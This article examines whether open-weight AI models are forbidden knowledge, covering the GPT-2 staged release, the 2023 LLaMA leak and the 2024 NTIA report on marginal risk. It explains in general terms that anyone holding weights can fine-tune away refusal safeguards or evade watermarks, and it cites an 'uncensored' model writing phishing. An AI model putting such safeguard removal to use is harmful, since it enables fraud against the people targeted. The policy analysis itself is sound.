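# Open-Weight AI Models as Forbidden Knowledge: From the LLaMA Leak to the NTIA Report

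## What model weights are, and when knowledge has been thought too dangerous to publish

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. Since about 2019, researchers, companies and governments have disagreed over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Supporters of publication want outsiders to be able to study and build on the models. Critics fear misuse and add that nobody can withdraw the weights once others have copied them. Physicists, biologists and computer security researchers had already argued over whether some knowledge is too dangerous to publish.

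### Weights, training and safeguards

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares a model's weights to numerical dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training on vast amounts of text until the predictions are good. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Engineers don't write these numbers by hand, and a person who read them would learn almost nothing. But the weights are most of what someone with suitable hardware needs to run the model.

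Changing a finished model costs far less than training one. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training it further on new data. A general model fine-tuned on product reviews, for example, will write product reviews. Developers use similar methods to build in safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can use fine-tuning to remove those safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that this requires minimal cost and effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for another purpose.

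The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model only through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore monitor requests, block some of them, cut off a user or quickly replace the model. It loses this control once it publishes the weights. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

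Open-weight models also differ from open-source ones. Open-source software comes with the code programmers need to study, change and redistribute it. An open-source AI model would have to come with enough code and information about its training for outsiders to do the same, although researchers still disagree about how much is enough. Many releases that developers call "open" contain the weights and little about the training data. Such a release resembles a finished program without its source code in that users see little of what went into it, but they can still alter the model substantially by fine-tuning it.

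### Forbidden knowledge and information hazards

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) applies to AI a concept already familiar from nuclear physics, synthetic biology and computer security. Hagendorff adopts a definition of forbidden knowledge as knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. He distinguishes three grounds on which people may object to it: the nature of the knowledge itself, mostly in religious settings; the methods of getting it, such as unethical experiments on human beings; and the consequences of making it public. He considers only the consequences, which is surely the right choice for model weights, since there is nothing taboo about a list of numbers. People do object to how developers collect training data, but that objection applies equally to closed models and so gives no reason to treat publication differently.

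Hagendorff argues that which knowledge should be forbidden depends on the time, the culture and one's ethical standpoint. He thinks the danger comes more from the political climate around a technology than from the technology itself.

Publication is also a matter of degree. Hagendorff ranks what researchers can release on a scale of eight levels, from least to most available:

1. a mere idea or concept
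2. a concept paper
3. pseudocode, which is an outline of a program that no computer can run
4. a detailed paper
5. the training data
6. trained models
7. source code
8. a ready-made product

The higher a release is on the scale, the less skill a stranger needs to use it. Trained models rank sixth, so publishing weights counts as a nearly complete release. Even that ranking is arguably too low for large language models, because weights run on freely available software, whereas someone with only the source code would still have to pay the whole cost of training.

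Hagendorff relates his concept to the information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable reader to work out the rest. He also describes attention hazards, where drawing attention to a potent possibility can raise the risk even if the details have long been public. Published weights look most like a data hazard, while a press release about a frighteningly good model is closer to an idea or attention hazard.

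Bostrom catalogues harms but does not recommend secrecy. He writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, and he warns that secrecy breeds corruption and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. This warning partly applies to AI companies, because a company that withholds its weights for safety reasons is also protecting a product. Hagendorff himself observes that withholding results can be a marketing strategy.

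### Two precedents: bird flu and GPT-2

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which are commonly used in place of people in influenza research. Ron Fouchier led the work at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led it at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people who caught it but did not spread from person to person. Before *Science* and *Nature* published the results, US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board had no legal power over publication.

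The board voted unanimously that December against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board wanted the journals to leave out the information needed to replicate the experiments, because it judged that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. Certain authorised researchers were to get the full details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

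In March the board withdrew its call for redaction, after the researchers had presented further unpublished data, clarified key points and revised their manuscripts (NSABB 2012). The Scientist reported in April that the director of the National Institutes of Health and the US health secretary agreed, and both papers appeared in full that year. H5N1 is therefore a poor precedent for successful withholding, but it does show the value of waiting. The board could reverse its advice only because the journals had not yet printed anything, whereas a decision to publish could not have been undone.

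In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* but, as an experiment, declined to release the full-size weights, the dataset or the training code. It feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, spam and abusive posts at scale, or to impersonate others online. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model instead. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit their number at first and give the field time for discussion.

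The company then released the model in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists a version with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied possible misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

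In August 2019, three months before the last stage of GPT-2's release, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own copy of the model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in rented computing, and stressed that the students had no earlier experience of language modelling. They argued that since many others could do the same, releasing the model would help people building defences. A student in Munich who had also replicated GPT-2 decided not to publish after talking to other researchers.

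When OpenAI released the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for several extremist positions. But OpenAI mostly watched public forums, and Hagendorff doubted that this could reveal private plans or the work of state-backed groups. It is also hard to credit the delay with the lack of reported misuse, because no wave of misuse followed the students' release either. The delay did gain some months, but a model of that size has since become very cheap to train. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019 and that a slightly better model now takes three hours and about $73.

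### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed terms from computer security. OpenAI spoke of "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public, and its critics replied that security through obscurity does not work. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether these lessons apply to AI research. They considered whether publishing a given piece of research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people trying to prevent misuse.

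How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication therefore matters most to people who can use a result but could not have discovered it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on whether a remedy exists and how hard it is to spread.

Disclosing software flaws does well on this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects little. Publishing biology research can fail the test. If a paper explains how to make a virus for which nobody can develop a vaccine, it gives attackers a weapon and defenders little they can use. If a treatment is within reach, publication may still be worthwhile. Shevlane and Dafoe add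 the example of nuclear engineering, where publishing a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that AI is less like software than AI researchers assume. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix. They conclude, tentatively, that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. It also leaves out all the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a result against publication on their test would not settle what a developer ought to do.

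Researchers often defend a release by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers ignore this consideration and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Hagendorff also rejects the excuse, partly on the ground that when some researchers hold back, others follow. But a government judging one model can hardly ignore the others already in circulation. The 2024 report of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) therefore focused on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond closed models, other existing technology and weights already public.

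### Where weights fit the concept badly

Bostrom's definition concerns true information, but a weights file is neither true nor false. The weights don't describe anything in the way that a genetic sequence describes a virus; they are the numbers a model uses to compute its output. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the file as having a dual nature, because it is information that people can inspect and copy and also a tool when run on the right computer.

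The biosecurity board could ask for redaction because a scientific paper has separable parts, so readers might learn that airborne spread between mammals was possible without learning the method. A model can't be usefully divided in this way. Microsoft researchers tried with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Shevlane observes that users either could do nothing with it or found substitute code online and could use it fully. He sees no middle point at which a user knows enough for only the beneficial uses.

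Model weights also differ from published research in how much they cost to reproduce. A competent laboratory might repeat a published virus experiment, but a reader who fully understands a paper on a leading AI model still lacks the computing power to train one. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect published weights to help most those who cannot afford the training. Because few organisations can produce the strongest models, withholding weights should keep a capability scarce for longer than withholding an idea would, provided all those organisations do so. For the same reason, outside researchers who want to examine such a model cannot make their own.

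### Not creating, not publishing, limiting access

A society that considers some capability too dangerous can intervene before anyone creates it. Hagendorff doubts that this is workable for basic research, because machine learning serves countless purposes, and he would consider it only for narrow applied work. He is not quite consistent, since at one point he calls it an ethical requirement to refrain from research in certain areas, but in his conclusion he wants limits only on how researchers share results. A language model's developer can intervene more modestly by removing dangerous material from the training data before training the model.

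Once a model exists, its developer can withhold it, delay its publication, or release it only to selected recipients. OpenAI did this in 2019. The approach fails if someone else replicates the model or if a recipient shares the file, and sharing it costs almost nothing.

Limiting access is different from either, because people can use the model. Shevlane calls this structured access. The developer keeps the weights and decides who can use the model and how. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, by approving users and restricting what they could build. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order and must screen the orders. A developer can later revoke a capability that proves harmful, and can let academics test the model's inner workings without handing it over. One objection is that this concentrates power in the companies. Shevlane answers that other bodies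 could make these decisions, or governments could regulate them, though in the early examples he describes, the developers set the terms themselves.

Structured access also depends on the weights not leaking. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, intending to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

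## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

The weights of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, leaked after about a week, even sooner than Stable Diffusion's. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

### From the announcement to the takedown notices

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B, named for their approximate number of weights in billions. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, and that this slowed work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. To prevent misuse, Meta chose a noncommercial licence and considered applications from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case. Successful applicants received the weights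 themselves, so this was not structured access.

Reports conflict on how strictly Meta vetted applicants. The Decoder cited many Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access without much questioning, whereas 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* mentions industry researchers whom Meta had turned down for no apparent reason. Both reports rely on applicants' own accounts, and hurried screening could well have produced both results.

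Then a user of the online forum 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. A torrent lets people download pieces of a large file from one another's computers, so the owner has no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the post to 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. Time zones don't explain the difference, since it was then Thursday morning in the United States. Someone also filed a request to add the link to Meta's code page, under the title "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently".

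The torrent held all four LLaMA models by 4 March, although Analytics India Magazine reported that the first post offered only the 7B and 65B models. That day Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, gave the size of the download as 235,164,838,073 bytes. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, who built LLaMA, list the four models at 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion weights. These add up to 117.4 billion weights, which would fill about 235 GB at two bytes each. The smallest and largest models alone would fill only 144 GB.

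Presser did not wait for the torrent to finish. In an interview he later published, Presser explained that the leaker had accidentally included the personal download link that Meta had sent with the approval. Presser publicised the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He had a complete copy on another company's servers about 90 minutes after he started work that night. Although identifying the leaker would not have undone the leak, Presser thought Meta could easily do so by matching the link to its records.

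Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. An engineer with both the leaked and official copies told The Verge that they matched. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research.

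Meta sent takedown requests, including one on 20 March in which its agent asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove Presser's download script on copyright grounds (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. This removed a convenient way to get the weights, but people who already had the weights kept their copies, and the torrent did not depend on GitHub.

### Why the files spread so easily

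A model's file size is roughly its number of weights multiplied by the storage per weight. Meta stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the 65B model takes up 130 GB (65 billion × 2 bytes) and the 7B model 14 GB. Quantisation shrinks these files by rounding each weight so that it fits in fewer bits. At four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and the files are a quarter of their original size.

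| Model | At 2 bytes per weight | At half a byte | Actual 4-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 65B | 130 GB | about 33 GB | 38.5 GB |

The actual sizes come from the *quantize* documentation for llama.cpp, a program for running such models. They exceed the simple estimate because the four-bit formats also store scaling factors for groups of weights, which brings the average to between 4.5 and 5 bits per weight. The rounding does surprisingly little damage. The 7B model's score worsened by about 4% on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

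Presser downloaded all four uncompressed models in 98 minutes. At the same speed, the compressed 65B model would take about 16 minutes and the compressed 7B model less than two. The compressed 7B model fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

Touvron and colleagues reported that training the largest model took 2,048 specialised chips about 21 days, or roughly a million chip-hours. At the rental price of about $2 an hour that Presser quoted, this comes to about $2 million, a cost that people using the leaked model did not have to bear.

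### What people built within weeks

On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook with four-bit weights. Gerganov (2023) wrote in the first version of the program's page, *llama.cpp*, that he had "hacked" it together in an evening and did not know whether it worked correctly. He had tried only the 7B model, whose text usually became incoherent after 30 or 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). Others quickly improved the program. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, recorded the 7B model running on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, on 11 March, at ten seconds per token. By 14 March it ran on an old Pixel 5 phone at one second per token.

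LLaMA was still awkward to use because it only continued the text a user typed. To get an explanation of relativity, a user had to write the beginning of one. On 13 March a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a version of the 7B model that followed instructions. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight chips, for less than $100. When the five student authors compared the two models' answers blind, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and OpenAI's model won 89. The test was small and the developers were the judges, but the result surprised them.

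Vicuna followed on 30 March. Its developers, from several universities, fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, for around $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) became known for claiming that the model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4, another OpenAI model, scored the answers to 80 questions, and the developers called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The compute figures are more informative than the scores. LMSYS lists 82,000 chip-hours for training LLaMA 7B, whereas fine-tuning Alpaca took 24.

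Something like Alpaca would probably have appeared without the leak. Meta had meant LLaMA to help researchers like those at Stanford, who asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights. The leak mattered more for hobbyists, because it let them run Gerganov's program without anyone's approval.

### Predictions, replies and a letter from the Senate

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote in a post that The Verge quoted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." He called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was more worried about the models' largely unknown capabilities. He argued that each widely distributed model gave someone another chance to discover a truly dangerous capability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA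 was now "in the worst place of all", fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. The model soon became more open to the public, but Meserole was right about the asymmetry, since Meta's licence still restricted Stanford and did nothing to stop criminals.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, replied that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time and that there seemed to be no documented cases. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they distinguished malicious use, which is meant to harm the recipient, from misuse by people trying to save time or make money, such as students who cheat on homework. They had many examples of misuse, but it does not require open weights, because ChatGPT cannot refuse to write essays. They thought the biggest threat was personalised conversation,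 which can persuade better than a mass message. In an update to the version on their own site, AI as Normal Technology, they discussed evidence that could change their view, such as malware written with language models turning up in actual attacks.

Their reply was a fair answer to people who treated the harm as already obvious. But they wrote within days of the leak, when LLaMA could hardly have had visible effects, so the lack of cases they reported concerned earlier models.

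Presser also expected little harm. He recalled the similar alarm over GPT-2 and thought that misusing a language model took talent and patience that criminals tend to lack. Yet in the same interview he imagined a model phoning grandmothers all day to trick them out of their bank details. He also accepted that publishing such models might become dangerous within the next ten years, so his disagreement with Ladish was partly about timing.

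On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about LLaMA (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). They accepted that full access allows research that closed systems do not, and that centralised AI could entrench a few companies. But they argued that a closed model's developer can respond to abuse, whereas LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors". They wrote that Meta should have known the model would spread, and that it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk.

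They put nine questions to the company, to be answered by 15 June. The main ones asked:

- what risk assessment Meta had made before the release, how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them
- what it had done since the leak to track misuse and limit the damage
- what it had done in training to stop the model from helping with fraud, self-harm or cybercrime
- whether it had considered giving researchers access through an interface or a restricted environment that Meta controlled
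- whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to release

The last two questions in the letter were about Meta's use of its customers' personal data.

The senators' evidence of harm was thin. They mentioned people using LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also wrote that Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca over incorrect and troubling answers, though Stanford had taken down only the public demonstration and gave hosting costs and weak content filters as its reasons. They noted that LLaMA would write a note from a supposed son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This comparison was correct but limited, because Meta had released a raw model without training it to refuse, and anyone with the weights could have removed such training anyway. The senators' question about an interface was stronger, because access through an interface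 would have given users no file to leak.

### No harm found, or nobody able to look?

Few harms have been traced to the leaked files. Apart from the Tinder profiles, *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, mentions a chatbot built on LLaMA that users prompted into hate speech, but its maker said he had obtained his copy legitimately. Later evidence concerns the wider family of models. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* shows an "uncensored" version of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, writing a phishing email. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) summarises research by the companies SentinelOne and Censys, who found criminals using open models, including Llama, for scams, phishing and disinformation. Ladish was evidently right that criminals would want such models, but neither source connects the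 crimes to the files of March 2023 or measures how much worse they were than crimes committed with other tools.

The shortage of known cases proves little if nobody could have noticed the misuse. OpenAI has a record of conversations with ChatGPT, but Meta had none for LLaMA, which ran on other people's computers, and a reader cannot tell from a phishing email which model wrote it. Taori and colleagues put a hidden statistical mark in the text from Alpaca's public demonstration, but acknowledged that people could get around this once they had the weights.

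A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that the leak caused a particular harm. If observers would notice that harm 90% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would notice it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. A catastrophe or a huge increase in total spam is closer to the first case, while a few thousand better-written scam emails are closer to the second. So the record after March 2023 is decent evidence against a disaster but very weak evidence about ordinary fraud.

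Meta's release of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, made the leak's separate effects even harder to trace. The models had up to 70 billion weights and a licence that allowed most commercial uses, so anyone who wanted a model comparable to the leaked one could now download it lawfully. If Meta would have released Llama 2 even without the leak, then the leak gave the public such a model about four and a half months early, and only harms that depended on that head start should be attributed to the leak.

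### The irreversibility argument

A developer cannot withhold a model after releasing it, so waiting keeps both choices open. This gives a reason to wait even when release looks beneficial on average, provided that the developer can use the time to learn something.

In an example with invented numbers, releasing a model brings a benefit *b* in each of two years. There is a 5% probability that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it also causes a single harm *H*. Releasing now is worth 2*b* − 0.05*H*. If the developer instead waits a year and learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, there is a 95% probability that it is safe and its release brings one year of benefit. Otherwise the developer doesn't release it, and there is no benefit or harm. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95*b*, regardless of the size of *H*.

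| Choice | If *H* = 10*b* | If *H* = 30*b* |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1.5*b* | 0.5*b* |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, release if safe | 0.95*b* | 0.95*b* |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, release anyway | 0.5*b* | −0.5*b* |

Releasing now is better than waiting with the smaller harm but worse with the larger one, although even then it would do more good than harm on average. The two options are equally good when *H* is 21*b*.

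If the developer learns nothing during the year, there is no reason to wait. It faces the same 5% risk as before and has lost a year of benefit. When *H* is 30*b*, never releasing is by then better than releasing. But never releasing is worth zero, which is less than the 0.5*b* from releasing at the start.

Learning a little during a delay may not justify it either. Suppose that *H* is 30*b* and that a year of testing would expose a dangerous model only half the time. Waiting is then worth about 0.23*b*, less than an immediate release. The tests would have to catch roughly 70% of dangerous models before waiting became the better choice. So irreversibility alone does not justify delay, and anyone who proposes one should say what the developer will test and how likely the tests are to find a problem. Supporters of openness add that publication itself produces much of the evidence. If so, the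 developer would learn less from a year of private testing.

The developer must also actually withhold the model while it waits. In February 2023, Meta tried to keep some control by sending the weights to approved researchers, but this gave each of them a copy to leak. Sharing weights with many researchers is much closer to publishing them than it looks. If 1,000 people receive a file and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%.

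### If someone else will release it anyway

Presser defended his copy of LLaMA with the familiar objection to restraint, that someone else will release the same thing. He argued that the torrent "isn't going anywhere" and that determined hackers could get the model without him. He was right that they could, but his copy cut the download from about six hours to less than two, and he assumed that thousands of people had used it. Taori and colleagues argued similarly that releasing Alpaca's weights would add minimal further risk once they had published its simple recipe. Each of these steps may have added little, but together they took a model meant for approved researchers to ordinary people's laptops in less than a fortnight.

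Meta's position in February was different because no copies of LLaMA were circulating yet. Another company could have trained an equivalent, since Touvron and colleagues had used only public data and many firms could afford the computing. But that would have taken time, and in the illustration a single year was enough to make waiting worthwhile.

Even when a rival is likely to release at once, the objection shows only that waiting has a smaller advantage, not that it has none. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will immediately publish an equivalent model, then in those cases the public gets both the benefit and the risk whatever the first developer does. The first developer's choice matters only in the remaining 20% of cases, where the comparison is the same as before. With *H* at 30*b*, the advantage of waiting shrinks from 0.45*b* to 0.09*b*.

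A benefit that goes only to the company that releases, such as reputation or a community of programmers who build on its models, can reverse the answer. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. That is a legitimate business reason to publish first, but it doesn't show whether the public is better off. A company that acts on it also makes a rival's release more certain, which gives every other developer a better excuse to publish.

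## The 2024 NTIA report on open model weights

In October 2023, less than five months after the senators wrote to Meta, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered AI safety in general. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. The NTIA, an agency within the Commerce Department, did this work. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that July. The report advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor them and prepare to act.

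### What the report covered

The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, but it needed at least "tens of billions" of weights. NTIA took this to exclude models with fewer than 10 billion.

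A size limit is easy to apply but becomes outdated as smaller models improve. The smallest LLaMA model, which hobbyists were running on laptops within days, would have fallen below this limit. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, and that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of weights.

The limit also excluded the clearest harm in the report. NTIA found that open image models had made it much easier to produce sexual abuse images of children and intimate images of people who had not consented, and judged the risk to be higher than with closed models or older technology. Yet Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of its main examples, has only 860 million weights. NTIA discussed the harm anyway, then listed it among the arguments against restricting large models, because such a restriction would not cover small ones. That gap is at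 least as good an argument for a better limit.

### Marginal risk

NTIA considered only marginal risks, and a risk had to meet three conditions to count as one:

1. It is greater when a model's weights are public than when the developer keeps them.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller AI models and other technology, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the risk from weights already public. This condition matters only for policies that would restrict publication.

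Dangerous instructions that anyone can find with a search engine therefore fail the second condition, however alarming they look coming from a chatbot.

The approach came largely from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Its 25 authors included Narayanan, who had answered the alarm over LLaMA with Kapoor, and employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. NTIA's first two conditions match the paper's definition of marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the paper's method. An analyst specifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of the marginal risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research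 on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They thought this partly explained the bitterness of the debate, because researchers had been answering different parts of the question.

NTIA's third condition makes sense because no law can recall weights that people already have. But the condition also lets the baseline rise with every release. Suppose each new model adds three units of risk and the government acts only when a single release adds five. Ten releases would then add 30 units without triggering a response. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It could have accounted for this in its test by measuring risk from a fixed date.

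Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had made the case for caution a few months earlier in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that openness had so far brought substantial net benefits and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers, but argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to publish, at least at first. Users could fine-tune away the safeguards or add dangerous abilities. Fixing a flaw would be slow, and nobody could make users install the fix, least of all those exploiting the flaw. They therefore recommended that, before publishing a model, developers assess what others could turn it into and consider alternatives such as staged release or structured access.

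These two papers contradict each other less than one might expect, because Kapoor and colleagues mostly asked what the evidence showed about existing models, while Seger and colleagues worried about models that nobody had built yet. One can accept both, and NTIA more or less did. The remaining disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof when a new model is about to be released.

### The arguments for openness, and NTIA's reservations

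The argument most relevant to safety, which Meta had also made for LLaMA, was that open weights let researchers study large models they cannot afford to train. NTIA gave the example of Llama 2, which let outsiders study how developers train models on human feedback. Kapoor and colleagues added that companies often retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat the experiments done on them. Safety filters also interfere with some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including abuse. NTIA cautioned that the same access helps careless developers ignore good safety practice and malicious ones build weapons. Some research also requires the training data, such as finding out how a model acquired a bias.

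Open weights also help with auditing, since independent testers can check a developer's safety claims and other developers can learn from the flaws they find. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing, though insufficient for the most thorough kind. It also warned that evaluation methods differ and that testers may be unable to say how a model can fail. Even if auditors need the weights, that alone doesn't justify publishing them, and Seger and colleagues proposed giving auditors special access instead. But developers may then choose their auditors, whereas anyone can test a published model without permission.

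Open weights can also help with cyber defence and privacy. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company. Security teams have fine-tuned open models to detect attacks, and software owners can use the same models as attackers to find flaws in their software. But NTIA noted that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally. It thought that, in the near term, attackers would find open weights most useful for phishing and similar deception. The same privacy that protects a hospital's records also prevents the developer from seeing a criminal's requests.

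NTIA compared models to books and television programmes, which cost a lot to make and little to copy. Markets for such goods tend to end up with a few large producers. Open weights let small firms build products without training a model or depending on a rival's service, but NTIA doubted that they would do much for competition among the developers of the most advanced models. Meta expected to have 350,000 of one kind of advanced chip by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. NTIA also warned that a company might publish a model to set the industry's standards and benefit from other people's unpaid improvements, which could make the market look more competitive than it was.

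Zuckerberg made Meta's case for open models in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a week before the NTIA report came out. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could scrutinise them, and that large institutions with more computing power could keep small bad actors in check. He also thought that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal the weights. He was open about Meta's commercial interests, noting that its business, unlike that of some competitors, did not depend on selling access to models.

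Zuckerberg's argument about large institutions works better for some threats than others. More computers can help a bank filter phishing emails, but they would not give a city a vaccine against a new virus. NTIA was more divided than Zuckerberg on foreign rivals. It thought that popular American models could strengthen alliances and help the United States shape global standards. It also feared that hostile governments would use the models for military work and need less of the computing power that US export controls on chips were meant to deny them. Publication also spreads weights further than theft does, because it gives them to every government and criminal group at once rather than to a single government.

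### The evidence on weapons

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons tasks compared with information on the internet. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available help. This was perhaps the report's most important factual claim, and NTIA supported it poorly. The sentence's only note gives a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold. Earlier on the same page, NTIA wrote that it "remains unclear" how the weapons information from open models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines. It cited a study by the American research institute RAND for that more cautious statement.

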